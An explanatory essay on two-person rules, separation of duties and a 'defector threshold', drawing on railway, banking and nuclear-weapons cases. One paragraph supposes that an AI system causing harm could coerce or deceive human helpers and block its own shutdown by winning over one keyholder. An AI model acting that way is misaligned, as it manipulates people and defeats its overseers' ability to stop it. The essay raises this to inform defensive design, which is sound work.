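# Two-person rules and separation of duties as defenses against a lone human defector

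## What the rules require and what they are meant to prevent

A two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to take part in an act, or to be present for it. Separation of duties divides a task into steps and assigns them to different people, so that no one person can both commit a wrong and conceal it. Banks, armed forces, laboratories and software companies use both, mainly against insiders, who already hold a key, a password or a post and so are not stopped by an ordinary lock. The best-known example is the pair of keys that a missile crew must turn together, but the practice is much older than missiles. A railway theft in 1855 illustrates most of its strengths and weaknesses.

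### The Great Gold Robbery

On the night of 15 May 1855, thieves took about £12,000 worth of gold bound for Paris from a South Eastern Railway mail train between London and the Channel port of Folkestone. The gold travelled in the guard's van in iron safes, each with two locks that took different keys. According to *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, the company kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone so that nobody could open a safe on the way. The arrangement may have been looser. According to an 1859 account that Pedersen also cites, an agent at either end of the line and the captain of the Channel steamer each had a full set of keys.

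Edward Agar, a professional thief, and William Pierce, whom the railway had dismissed some years before, set out to copy both keys. Agar later confessed and gave evidence at the trial, and *The Great Train Robbery* (Willmore, 2025) transcribes The Times's report of it. One key came from an insider, William Tester, a clerk in the traffic superintendent's office who handled the letters to Chubb, the locksmith, when the company had its locks altered in 1854. Tester brought a new key to a beer shop near London Bridge station, and Agar took it into a bedroom and pressed it into wax.

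The thieves copied the other key without help from its keepers. Agar learned where the Folkestone office kept it by having a box of gold coins sent to himself by the same line and watching a clerk fetch the key from a cupboard. On a later visit, when both men on duty had gone out to meet the Boulogne boat, Pierce walked into the empty office, brought the key to Agar at the door for a second impression, and put it back. One of the men who had been on duty told the court that he had known the office to be left empty perhaps a dozen times.

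James Burgess, the train's guard, gave Agar the privacy he needed. He let Agar ride in the van seven or eight times to try the copied keys until they turned, and he hid him under an apron on the night of the robbery. Agar replaced the gold with lead shot and resealed the boxes. Each safe had two locks, but the company had been using only one. When Chubb inspected the safes afterwards, he found all the second locks so corroded from disuse that their own keys would not open them.

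A safe with two locks enforces a two-person rule if different people hold the keys, because both must take part in the single act of opening it. The railway also had a form of separation of duties. A clerk weighed the boxes in London, and other people weighed them at Boulogne and again in Paris. One box was 40 pounds light at Boulogne, and because the Paris weights matched the Boulogne weights, the company's investigators could rule out the French leg of the journey. The weighing did not prevent the theft, but it revealed it within a couple of days. The company left other duties undivided. Tester both corresponded with the locksmith and drew up the guards' roster, where the words "and May", added in his handwriting, kept Burgess on the mail train for a second month.

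Pedersen also distinguishes engineered from human enforcement. A safe that will not open with one key enforces the rule physically, while a colleague who is supposed to watch enforces it only if he watches. Pedersen attributes the defeat of 1855 to a failure of human enforcement, because nobody forced a lock. Chubb's evidence strengthens the point, since a device does not enforce the rule when staff leave half of it unlocked. Even the best engineered rule depends on some procedure, at least for deciding who gets the keys.

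The conspirators kept their secret for more than a year. By then Agar had been convicted of another offense, and Pierce had kept the money Agar meant for his former partner, Fanny Kay. She went to the governor of Newgate Prison, and the arrests followed in November 1856, as British Transport Police recount. The judge, Baron Martin, said in his summing-up that people had once heard a great deal about the attachment of clerks to their employers, and that the great companies had done away with it, as The Leader reported that week in *The Great Bullion Robbery*. Rules of this kind partly replace that attachment.

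### Safe-deposit boxes and the committee of 1904

The two-person rule is older than the Cold War, although some writers on security, including one Pedersen quotes, date it to that period. The railway safes robbed in 1855 already had two locks. Pedersen infers that such safes were in use before then, because no account of the crime treats them as a novelty.

American bankers were the first people known to have written the practice down as a set of rules, and they were worried about lawsuits. After someone emptied a customer's box at a Pittsburgh safe-deposit company, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania found in 1878 that the company had failed to take ordinary care. At night a thief would have needed the company's key to the vault and the customer's key to the box, but during business hours the vault stood open and the customer's key was enough.

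In September 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association reported on the liability of safe-deposit companies at a meeting in New York. It complained that attendants often handled both keys while the customer was out of sight, and it blamed courtesy on one side and laziness on the other. It recommended that a company never keep a key to a box it has rented out and never leave an open vault unattended. It also wanted two people present whenever staff open or close the vault, a second person to take part in setting the time lock, and the customer to see the box go back into its place. Pedersen found no older document setting out such precautions for an industry, though a literature search can only show that the practice is at least that old.

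By 1914 an Illinois company could tell the courts, as a matter of routine, that the customer and the company had to act together to open a safe-deposit box. This arrangement has an advantage over giving two colleagues a key each, because the customer and the company each have something to lose to the other and so have a reason to insist on the rule. Two employees of the same firm may have no such reason, and may well be friends.

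### How a rule fails

The most obvious failure is collusion, in which two or more insiders, or an insider and an outsider, knowingly work together. A second person checks the first only as long as he does not come to share the first one's purpose. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes the assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her bodyguards in October 1984. Some months earlier, she had sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Both guards were Sikhs; one was a long-serving favorite of hers and the other was a recent addition.

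The same case shows how a superior who is exempt from a precaution can undermine it. Officials had proposed moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of Gandhi's compound, and she refused on the grounds that she could not claim to be secular while removing one community from her house. Her reason was respectable, but if the person at the top can waive a precaution, it binds only the people below, and an adversary who can influence that person doesn't need to influence anyone else.

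Criminals can coerce honest staff into helping them. At the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004, the vault would open only if two managers worked together, so the thieves seized both men's families. The managers worked until the bank closed, then let the gang in to take about £26 million. Bunn and Sagan point out that no background check can keep people from acting to protect their families. Pedersen describes a 1983 robbery at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow, where two guards each knew part of the vault combination. Keeping their identities secret was part of the protection, but an employee working with the robbers had revealed who they were. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both guards until they gave in.

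An adversary can get the second person's consent by deceiving him about what he is approving. The second person is then a dupe, an insider who helps the adversary without knowing it. The Northern Bank gang also used some deception, arriving at the managers' homes dressed as policemen. An adversary with borrowed or copied credentials does not need the second person to be present, as at Folkestone, where the thieves copied a key in wax.

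Routine violations don't require an adversary. Staff skip the rule because it is slow, they trust each other, or one of them is at lunch. The attendants who held both keys in 1904 meant no harm, and presumably neither did whoever first left the railway's second locks open. But somebody can later exploit the violation. Finally, somebody may be able to cause the harm by a route the rule does not cover. In 1971 burglars tunnelled into the vault of a London branch of Lloyds Bank from a shop two doors away, so the number of keys to the vault door made no difference.

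### The defector threshold

These failures are easier to compare with a number attached. Call an insider who knowingly helps the adversary a defector. The defector threshold is the smallest number of defectors who can complete a harmful act by the easiest route open to them. If d(r) is the number of defectors that route r requires, the threshold is

D = the minimum of d(r) over all routes r.

Suppose a storeroom's front door has two locks, with the keys held by different people, and a caretaker can open its side door alone. The front route needs two defectors and the side route needs one, so D = 1. Adding a third lock to the front door, with its key held by a third person, changes the pair from (2, 1) to (3, 1), but D is still 1 because the caretaker can still use the side door alone. Adding a second lock to the side door, with its key held by someone else, raises D to 2.

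The threshold is the number of people who must cooperate to cause the harm, not the number of locks or signatures. Suppose a theft from a company's accounts stays hidden only if someone enters a false payment, someone approves it, and someone lets it pass when comparing the books with the bank statement. If three different employees do these jobs, the threshold is three. If the clerk who enters payments also compares the books, it is two. If he also has the approver's password, he can do it alone. The threshold also depends on which harm is being considered. When the three jobs are separated, stealing the money takes two people, and stealing it without discovery takes three.

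Under this definition, a coerced employee counts as a defector because he knows whom he is helping. Coercion doesn't change the threshold, the number of defectors an attack needs, but it does change how hard it is to recruit each one. Deception and copied keys lower the threshold, because a person who is tricked or whose key is copied is not a defector. For some methods of attack it falls to zero, as it did for the men with the tunnel. The threshold that matters is the one in force on the day of the attack, and staff habits may have reduced it to one even if the organization chart shows two.

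### Acting and blocking

Many organizations want more flexibility than requiring two specific people allows. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of n authorized people can carry out an act. For example, a bank might let any two of its five officers open the vault. Cryptographers can enforce the same rule mathematically by splitting a secret into shares.

When a rule requires k of n people to take part in an act, the blocking number is the smallest number of people who can prevent the act by refusing. It equals n − k + 1, because that many refusals leave only k − 1 people.

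| Rule | People needed to act | People needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

Under a 2-of-2 rule, it takes two people to act, and either can block. Under 3-of-5, it takes three to act and three to block, because if only two refuse, the other three can still go ahead. The number needed to act and the number needed to block always add up to one more than the number of people authorized. In a fixed group, requiring one more person to act therefore lowers the number needed to block by one, and the only way to raise both numbers is to authorize more people. But when an act requires two people, authorizing more also creates more pairs who could misuse their authority together. There are three such pairs under 2-of-3 and 45 under 2-of-10, and an adversary needs only one of them.

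Blocking other people's work can do as much damage as taking a harmful action. In 2008 Terry Childs, the only administrator with the passwords to San Francisco's city network, locked the city out of its own systems for weeks and at first refused to give up the passwords even from jail, as Pedersen recounts. Illness and holidays can also block work under a strict 2-of-2 rule, which requires both people, and this is one reason they end up lending each other their keys.

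The right rule depends on whether the act is dangerous or protective. A high k suits a dangerous act, such as opening a vault. But if two people must both agree to a protective act, such as shutting down a machine that has begun to do harm, a single defector can prevent it by doing nothing. Protective acts therefore call for a low k. If any one of five people can press the button, a shutdown is blocked only if all five defect. A dangerous process can also be set to lapse unless two people renew it, so that either can end it by declining. The drawback of both arrangements is that one malicious or nervous person can stop the machine for no good reason. Where a needless stop would be a disaster, a rule such as 2-of-3 or 3-of-5 is a better compromise, because a lone defector can neither cause the shutdown nor prevent it.

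The threshold matters for artificial intelligence because an AI system trying to cause harm might still need people for part of it, such as carrying a drive out of a building, working with a pathogen, or approving a change that the AI cannot approve on its own. It could look for someone to persuade, pay, threaten or fool, and among many candidates it might well find one. Finding several is presumably harder, especially if they must hold specific posts at the same time and the plan fails if any of them reports the approach. How much harder depends on how independent their choices are. The blocking number matters for the same reason. If two people must both act to switch the system off, the AI can prevent it by winning over one of them.

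## Nuclear weapons

On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum No. 160, on American nuclear weapons operated by NATO allies. An accompanying paper by Jerome Wiesner, chair of the President's Science Advisory Committee, discussed permissive action links, the coded locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right numbers. Wiesner listed four aims for the locks. The first was to guard against "an individual psychotic". The others were to satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, to stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle, and to make the weapons useless to any group or foreign power that seized them. Pedersen found no earlier document on two-person control of nuclear weapons.

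A two-person rule mainly protects against a lone madman, who has no partner. It is less useful against a company of soldiers that has seized a bunker, because they can easily supply a second person. A code that nobody on the spot knows is a better defense against a group. The American system therefore uses codes and staff screening as well as pairs of people, and in the missile force it also lets one crew stop another.

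### Two people who know the job

The U.S. Air Force calls its version of the rule the two-person concept. Under its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), commanders mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Each of the two must be certified as reliable, trained in nuclear safety and assigned to the task. Each must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. The *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) has since replaced that instruction but keeps both the concept and the zones.

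The ability to detect a wrong act is the most demanding of these conditions. A cook can watch a technician open a panel on a warhead without knowing whether the panel should be open. Pedersen found no such condition in a 1979 report for the Navy, which asked only for a "two-man rule". Requiring this ability makes the rule expensive, because the second person has to understand the work nearly as well as the first. Cost was one reason pathogen laboratories later resisted the nuclear model.

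A violation occurs whenever a lone person in a no-lone zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or a critical component, whether or not he touches it. Someone may go to the lavatory unobserved if there is nothing there to tamper with and his colleagues know where he is. An emergency that threatens people or the weapon excuses a breach, but a war exercise does not. The Air Force also bars the person who controls the entrance from serving as the partner of someone inside, and bars two people with only provisional certificates from forming a pair. Team members who see something wrong must stop it and report it.

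Seals take the place of a second person because nobody can watch launch equipment constantly. For the Minuteman III, a land-based missile, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires a two-person team to fit seals to the launch panels and code devices, and a team to inspect them at every crew change. If the seals on an item are broken or in doubt, two people must keep control of it until the seals are sound again. The 2013 instruction also separates duties by barring the people who store and count certain seals from installing them. But Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal in common commercial and government use. Testers defeated every type, in about five minutes on average, without leaving traces that the usual inspections would catch.

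### Launching a Minuteman

Two officers share each shift in an underground launch center. One of them may sleep only if the blast door is secure, the codes are locked away and no outsider is in the room. When a launch order arrives, both must authenticate it by checking it against sealed codes they hold before they send the command to enable or launch the missiles. The codes and launch keys have long been kept in a steel safe with two padlocks, and each officer knows the combination to only one. To launch the missiles, the officers must turn their keys together. Wellerstein (2018) notes in *Two-man rule* that the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, citing a description of the older Titan II missile.

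With these precautions alone, two crew members in the same bunker could still conspire to start a nuclear war, so other crews provide a further check. Each center is responsible for ten missiles, and five centers make up a squadron. A launch command from one center counts as one vote, and the missiles launch promptly only if a second center also votes. A lone vote starts a timer, which must run for at least 30 minutes under the current rules, last amended by the U.S. Air Force in December 2024. This gives the other crews time to notice the command and cancel it. Any crew that sees signs of an unauthorized command must begin cancelling it immediately. The lone vote presumably exists so that one surviving center could still launch after an attack had destroyed the rest.

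An unauthorized launch by this route therefore requires four officers in two centers, or two officers in one center if no other crew in the squadron acts for half an hour. It also requires the codes that unlock the missiles, which crews receive only with a launch order. A prompt launch requires two centers, but a single center can cancel a lone vote, following the principle that a dangerous act should require more people than preventing it.

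The safety rules also cover the case where only one center in a squadron can still monitor the missiles and cancel commands. Its crew must get rid of the launch codes and keep only the code for cancelling, and both officers must stay awake. At a high level of alert, the Air Force can restore the launch codes, but it then puts two full crews in the center and requires both to authenticate the order, so the number of officers stays at four. However, a lone center may keep its launch codes during such an alert while it waits for the second crew, which reduces the number of officers to two.

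Command aircraft are another possible route to an unauthorized launch, because they can send launch commands by radio unless crews on the ground block them. If no launch center can block them, technicians must lock the missiles in the safe position by hand. Access to a launch center also depends on what a person knows. A wing commander may visit while one officer sleeps only if he is the sole visitor, holds a reliability certificate and does not know the current unlock codes. He must also never have seen the Air Force's studies of how someone might launch a missile without authorization.

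### Split codes and submarine crews

The idea of the permissive action link dates from 1958 at the latest. According to a Brookings Institution study that Pedersen summarizes, early versions were combination locks that required two separate codes. Later ones were electromechanical, and a two-person team entered the codes through a portable box. A 1973 Sandia report describes how technicians changed the codes under "split knowledge", in which one man set half of the code and another set the other half. On a five-digit lock, one saw the first two digits, the other saw the last two, and both saw the middle digit.

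Each man was thus missing two digits. If the digits ran from 0 to 9, he had 100 combinations left to try, compared with 100,000 for a stranger. Splitting the code therefore works only if nobody leaves either man alone with the lock for long. The links protect much better against the people who guard or carry a weapon, because those people don't need to know any of the code. If the code is kept elsewhere, even a whole garrison that defected could not use the weapon.

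When Brookings published its study in 1987, American missile submarines had no such locks and relied on the size of the crew. An officer announced to everyone on board that a launch order had arrived. Two teams of officers then verified it, and neither team included the captain, the navigator or the weapons officers. Crew members who had no part in the launch sequence held the keys and handed them to those who did. A rogue captain would have needed many accomplices. The size of the crew gave less protection against a convincing false order, because the whole crew could have been deceived and only the two verifying teams checked whether the order was genuine.

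### What screening adds

The armed forces also try to make each member of the pair less likely to defect. Moon's *Russian-American Cooperation on Personnel Reliability* lists measures that personnel reliability programs often include beyond an ordinary background check: frequent drug and alcohol tests, psychological evaluation, polygraphs and sometimes restrictions on private travel. Screening and the two-person rule strengthen each other. If two people's choices are independent, halving the chance that each will defect cuts the chance that both will to a quarter of what it was.

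But the programs miss people. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten 2019), a paper on threats from inside nuclear command systems, recounts Herbert Abrams's 1991 study of the submarine base at Bangor, Washington. About 5,000 service members worked there, and just over a fifth held reliability certificates. Within one year, certified people at the base committed two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide. None of these was an attack with a nuclear weapon, but they show that the program had passed unstable people as stable.

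Screening also relies on colleagues to report what they see, and often they don't. Yemeni authorities arrested Sharif Mobley in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He had earlier worked at five American nuclear power plants, and had called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. According to Bunn and Sagan, apparently none of those union members reported him, although the rules required it. A two-person rule has the same serious weakness, because the second person provides no protection if he notices something and keeps quiet.

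Schouten describes a 1990 study by Bruce Hoffman and colleagues of 62 insider crimes outside the nuclear industry. Money was the motive in 92 percent of the cases where insiders conspired with one another, but in only 68 percent of those where an insider acted alone. Most of the other lone insiders acted from emotional disturbance, including anger at an employer. A rule that stops the disturbed loner Wiesner had in mind does not stop people who want money and can find a partner who wants it too. To screen for them, investigating debts may be more useful than psychological testing.

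### The Russian third person

Moon, who managed American programs that helped Russia secure its warheads after the Cold War, compares the two countries' practices. American officials explained their two-person rule to the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the Russian defense ministry that looks after nuclear warheads. The Russians described a three-person rule, under which a supervisor watches two people carry out any operation on a warhead. If the supervisor is independent of the other two, a plot needs three defectors instead of two. If the other two are used to obeying him, corrupting him may be most of what a plot requires.

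The Russians also worried about collusion between groups. At the stations where warheads moved between trains and trucks, they insisted on bulletproof glass inside the operations center to keep the train's guards apart from the site's guards, even while the two groups exchanged custody documents. The Americans did not understand why the glass was needed, since everyone in the room had the same clearance. The American system had no equivalent separation within a site.

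American programs tested staff at random and punished those who failed. The Russians tested people shortly before an operation and took anyone unfit off the job, often without further consequences. People might be more willing to admit to a hangover, or to report a friend's, under the milder Russian system, though Moon gives no figures on either. Russian officers also spent most of their careers at one remote base, among families who knew each other well enough to notice odd behavior. The same closeness could make it easier to find an accomplice. Shared hardship can also weaken everyone at once. According to a Russian television program that Moon cites, these officers earned no more than $70 a month in the mid-1990s, and adding a third officer protects less if he has the same money troubles as the other two.

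In January 2001 a Russian delegation visited the US Navy's base at Kings Bay, Georgia, and two of its members swapped identity cards to show that security still depends on people. The contractor who checked the cards at the last barrier let both of them in. When the Russians revealed the trick, the guards drew their weapons, and the Navy never again invited the delegation's directorate to a Navy nuclear base.

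### Open doors and shared answers

*4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules*, an Associated Press story published by CBS News, describes two violations by missile crews in the spring of 2013. In April, a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota left the blast door of its launch center open while one of the two officers slept. In May, a crew at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana did the same. The rules allow an officer to nap only when the several-ton door is shut, because an intruder would otherwise face a single waking officer and might get at the codes.

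A maintenance worker found the deputy commander at Malmstrom asleep and reported it. She denied it at first, then confessed and said her crew commander had encouraged her to lie. At Minot, one of the officers admitted having done the same thing "a few" times before. Officials with direct knowledge of missile operations told the AP that more such violations had gone undetected, but they gave no number. The Air Force replied that its other safeguards had kept the missiles secure, and an intruder would indeed have had to pass several layers of security on the surface first. But in each case, the two officers responsible for enforcing the rule broke it together.

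The second scandal was larger. Investigators looking into drug use examined the phones of three Malmstrom missile officers and found answers to the monthly proficiency test. The number of officers implicated rose over the following weeks, so accounts give different totals depending on the date of their count.

| Announcement or report | Officers implicated | How the number breaks down |
|---|---|---|
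| January 2014, first announcement | 34 | 1 who sent answers, 16 who received them, 17 who admitted at least knowing |
| 30 January 2014 | 92 | Suspected of cheating or of tolerating it |
| Investigation report, February 2014 | 98 | 79 cases substantiated, 9 not, 10 kept by criminal investigators |
| 27 March 2014 | 100 | 82 facing discipline, 9 cleared, 9 still with criminal investigators |

*34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe* (Garamone) gives the first count, and *High Plains Grifters* (Thompson, 2014) gives the second. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), a thesis that draws on the investigation report, breaks down the 98. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, whose command runs the missile force, explained the final total in *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014). PBS reported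 that at least 82 officers faced discipline.

The 92 were almost half of Malmstrom's nearly 200 launch officers. Four officers were at the center of the ring, and the telephones held evidence of cheating from November 2011 to November 2013. Hardly any of the officers needed the answers to pass. When the Air Force retested the missile force, 97 of the first 100 officers passed. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, and officers felt that they had to get 100. Former officers told Thompson that the practice was common and that loyalty sustained it, because colleagues had to cover the shifts of anyone who failed. One said he had felt guilty at first, and then he and his friends had "joined with the herd".

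The cheating is worrying because a two-person rule assumes that the second officer will object to what the first one does, and none of the 34 officers in the first count had reported the cheating. If the Air Force had drawn two-person crews at random from 200 officers, of whom 92 were implicated, about one crew in five would have consisted of two implicated officers. The share would have been higher if friends had asked to serve together. The problem was not confined to one squadron, since the Air Force removed the commanders of all three missile squadrons at the base for poor oversight. Crews miles apart, who are supposed to check each other's launch commands, belonged to the same circle of friends and took the same tests. Still, neither affair was an attempt to launch a missile without authority, and texting a test answer to a friend does not show that an officer would help that friend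 start a war.

### When more guards mean less security

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, had described this kind of weakness ten years earlier in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which argued that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Engineers add spare parts because independent parts seldom fail together, but guards may not be independent, since one grievance or corrupt superior can affect them all. An added guard may also be the traitor. Guards may shirk, each assuming that another is paying attention, and managers who believe they have plenty of protection may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

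Adding a guard reduces the risk from a defector if the harm requires his cooperation, but increases it if he can do the harm alone. Suppose that each guard independently has a 1 percent chance of being a defector. One guard then brings a 1 percent risk, and ten guards bring a 9.6 percent risk that at least one is a defector. The extra nine make matters worse if any guard can do the harm alone, as a bodyguard with a gun can. But if the harm takes two particular guards acting together, the chance that both are defectors is only 1 in 10,000.

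The second figure assumes that the guards defect independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a common cause, such as a shared political grievance, leads both guards to defect. The chance that both defect then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. Careful screening of individuals will not reduce this risk much if the cause arises after the screening and affects the whole unit.

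There is evidence for each part of Sagan's argument. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry, although that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the staff were guards and how many thefts they prevented. Members of the Pakistani armed forces took part in at least two attempts to assassinate President Pervez Musharraf, and Ahmed Wali Karzai, the Afghan president's brother, was killed by his own chief guard in 2011.

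Shirking is easier to document. Before Major Nidal Hasan shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009, two offices of an FBI-led counterterrorism task force each wrongly believed the other was monitoring his messages to a foreign extremist. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough uranium for thousands of weapons, and hammered on the wall of the storage building. Guards inside heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work. A new alarm system had been giving ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months.

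Bunn also saw overconfidence weaken security at a Russian institute in the mid-2000s. Staff leaving the vault had to pass two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian. On Thursdays, work in the next building set off the American one, so the staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. They might have been more reluctant to switch it off if it had been the only detector. An insider would have planned his theft for a Thursday. The Malmstrom and Minot crews may have reasoned in a similar way about the blast door, given all the guards and fences above them. The Air Force later defended itself by pointing to the many other safeguards.

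These cases come largely from a guide to failures, so they cannot show how often extra guards succeed. They also do not show that one person would be safer than two. The maintenance visit at Malmstrom is a small example in favor of redundancy, because someone outside the crew reported the sleeping officer when neither crew member had. Sagan's objections apply most strongly to a second person who shares the first one's friends, commander and incentives.

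### Conspiracies of insiders

Bunn and Sagan conclude that nuclear sites should protect themselves against small groups of insiders as well as individuals, but many do not. In a survey of security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat. None gave that rating to a group of insiders, and only a few called such a conspiracy even "somewhat credible". Yet in 1998 a group of insiders tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb, from one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities. The Russian security service said it had foiled the plot.

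Conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in the 1990 study by Hoffman and colleagues. If that share held for nuclear sites, a well-enforced two-person rule would obstruct a large majority of insider crimes. However, the sample was small and included only crimes that came to light. The share under weak rules is also weak evidence of the share under strong ones, because a thief who can act alone has no reason to look for a partner. If every vault required two people, some of these thieves would give up and others would recruit an accomplice.

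Bunn and Sagan recommend that managers ask a "red team", a group playing the enemy, to work out how several insiders might steal material together. The team needs some independence to be useful. At Y-12 in the years up to 2003, the guards' managers told them up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target and how many attackers would come. The guard force earned ratings of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses. Several guards also said they had disabled the sensors that recorded when a laser had "shot" them.

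### The president

All these precautions apply to the people who carry out a nuclear order, but the president of the United States can give the order alone. The president contacts a military command center and reads out a code from a card. The officers there confirm that the caller is the president and send the order to the crews. The president may consult the secretary of defense and the generals, but no law or procedure requires any of them to agree. Missile crews may fire only on a "valid, properly authenticated" order, and an order from an unstable president would also pass that test.

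The defector threshold for a launch without good reason is therefore one, if that person is the president. Requiring two launch centers does not help, because every crew would receive the same authentic order. An officer can refuse an order he believes is unlawful, but he would have to do so on his own initiative, within minutes, and knowing very little about the circumstances. Because a squadron has five centers and needs only two votes to launch, four centers in every squadron ordered to fire would have to refuse to prevent a prompt launch.

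Defenders of the U.S. president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch argue that the president may have to decide quickly, because a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, and that an elected civilian should control the weapons. Requiring a second official, such as the vice president, to consent would prevent a president from ordering a launch alone. But that official could then block retaliation by refusing or being unreachable, and an enemy who knew this could try to kill or isolate either person.

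## Banks and the record of workplace fraud

The public record shows no unauthorized launch of a nuclear missile, so the evidence on two-person rules in the missile force consists of lapses, tests and scandals. Banks have a fuller record because employees steal from them regularly, investigators work out how, and a professional association counts how many people took part.

### Vaults, payments and trades

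Under dual control of a vault, two employees hold different keys or know different parts of the combination, so neither can open the door alone. This prevents the simplest theft from a bank, in which a trusted employee stays late and leaves with the cash. The FDIC's *Other Assets and Liabilities* (2018), a checklist from the agency that insures American bank deposits, has examiners determine whether opening and closing the vault require dual control and whether someone counts the currency without warning. The surprise count matters because dual control ends when the money leaves the vault, and a teller then handles a drawer of cash alone all day.

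The usual safeguard for payments is the maker-checker rule. One employee, the maker, enters the payee, the account number and the amount, and another, the checker, reviews the entry and releases the money. The rule stops a clerk from inventing an invoice and paying it to himself, and stops an outsider who has stolen one employee's password. *Mitigation Strategy*, a bank's guide for its business customers, recommends the rule mainly against unauthorized transfers caused by cyberattacks, and notes that a payment can leave within minutes of being submitted. Baker Boyer, another American bank, says the rule also protects against dishonest employees and typing mistakes.

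Maker-checker combines a two-person rule with separation of duties. Its weakness is that the checker often sees only what the maker entered. If the maker attaches a forged invoice, an honest checker may approve it, allowing a lone defector to steal the money. To catch the forgery, the checker needs information from another source, for example from a call to the supplier on a number he looked up himself. Thieves can also deceive everyone who approves a payment, as they did in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

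Firms that trade in financial markets separate trading from settlement. Traders, who make up the front office, decide what to buy and sell. The back office confirms each trade with the other party, pays for it and records it. This division prevents a trader from hiding a loss, because someone else receives the exchange's statements and compares them with the firm's books. A trader may hide losses without stealing anything, in the hope of winning the money back before anyone notices. That hope gives him a reason to take bigger risks as the losses grow.

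Staff have to repeat all these checks constantly, mostly on honest transactions. The OCC's *Internal Control*, a handbook for examiners of American national banks, notes that even well-trained people with the best intentions get distracted, careless, tired or confused. A checker who has approved thousands of genuine payments has little reason to expect the next one to be false.

### Coercing both keyholders

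In the robberies at Brink's-Mat in 1983 and the Northern Bank in 2004, the thieves forced both keyholders to follow the dual-control procedure.

Six armed, masked men entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse soon after 6:30 a.m. on 26 November 1983. According to Pedersen, the employee who had told them which two guards could open the vault had also given them a key to the front door and information about the alarms. He pretended to be one of the victims during the robbery. Once the two guards gave in, the robbers left with three tons of gold in 76 boxes and two boxes of diamonds.

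The only willing insider contributed information and did not need the power to open the vault. Many of his colleagues probably had the same information, since people who work together tend to know who carries the keys.

The Northern Bank robbers may have had no willing insider. On the evening of Sunday, 19 December 2004, three men went to the home of a bank official outside Belfast. Two stayed to hold his family, and the third drove him to his supervisor's house in County Down, where other members of the gang had already taken control. The gang took the supervisor's wife away and gave both officials instructions. On Monday, after the other staff had left at six, the officials let in the robbers, who took two hours to empty the vault. Police later arrested one of the officials on suspicion of conspiring with the robbers, but a court found him not guilty.

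Neither theft needed two willing defectors. The Brink's-Mat thieves had one willing insider and coerced two others. In the Northern Bank robbery, if the verdict was right, the thieves coerced two insiders and had no willing help. The two-person rule still made both crimes harder, because the thieves had to control two people at once to open the vault. In Belfast, this meant holding hostages from two households through a night and a working day, which a smaller gang might not have managed.

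Coercion also removes one of the main risks of recruiting an accomplice. An honest employee who is offered money can report it at little risk to himself, but one whose wife is a hostage has a strong reason to keep quiet and can expect the other keyholder to do the same. The two men's decisions are then far from independent, because the same gang has given both the same reason to comply.

Pedersen describes a procedure that a security consultant recommends for opening a credit union, a bank owned by its customers, in the morning. One employee goes in alone while a colleague watches from outside, with a telephone line open between them. The first employee checks the building, comes out to give an all-clear sign, and goes back in. Because the two are apart, robbers waiting inside would find only one employee, who cannot open the vault alone, and the watcher could call the police. The procedure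 would not have helped in Belfast, where the gang took both men at home.

Uncertainty about who would hold the keys would have helped more there. Suppose a bank trusts five officers with the vault. If any two of them can open it at any time, a gang can choose the two officers whose families are easiest to seize. If the bank instead draws two names by lot each morning and gives only those officers the keys, a gang that seizes two families the night before has a one in ten chance of picking the right pair. A time lock, which will not open before a set hour even with the right combination, similarly makes the keyholders useless to robbers for part of the day. The bankers' committee of 1904 had already wanted two people to take part in setting the time lock.

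Most bank thieves in the United States seem to avoid vaults. Pedersen reports that the FBI recorded more than 4,000 robberies, burglaries and larcenies at banks in 2014, and that only 174 involved a vault. Dual control may be part of the reason, but thieves may also avoid vaults because the doors are thick and a teller's drawer is quicker to empty.

### Barings: one man on both sides

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 after huge trading losses at its futures subsidiary in Singapore. Nick Leeson had joined the subsidiary in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He was authorized to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other, which should have carried little risk. He also bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices without permission. Because he ran the back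 office as well, he could alter the number and details of his trades in the records and put the losses in secret accounts, as the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) explains.

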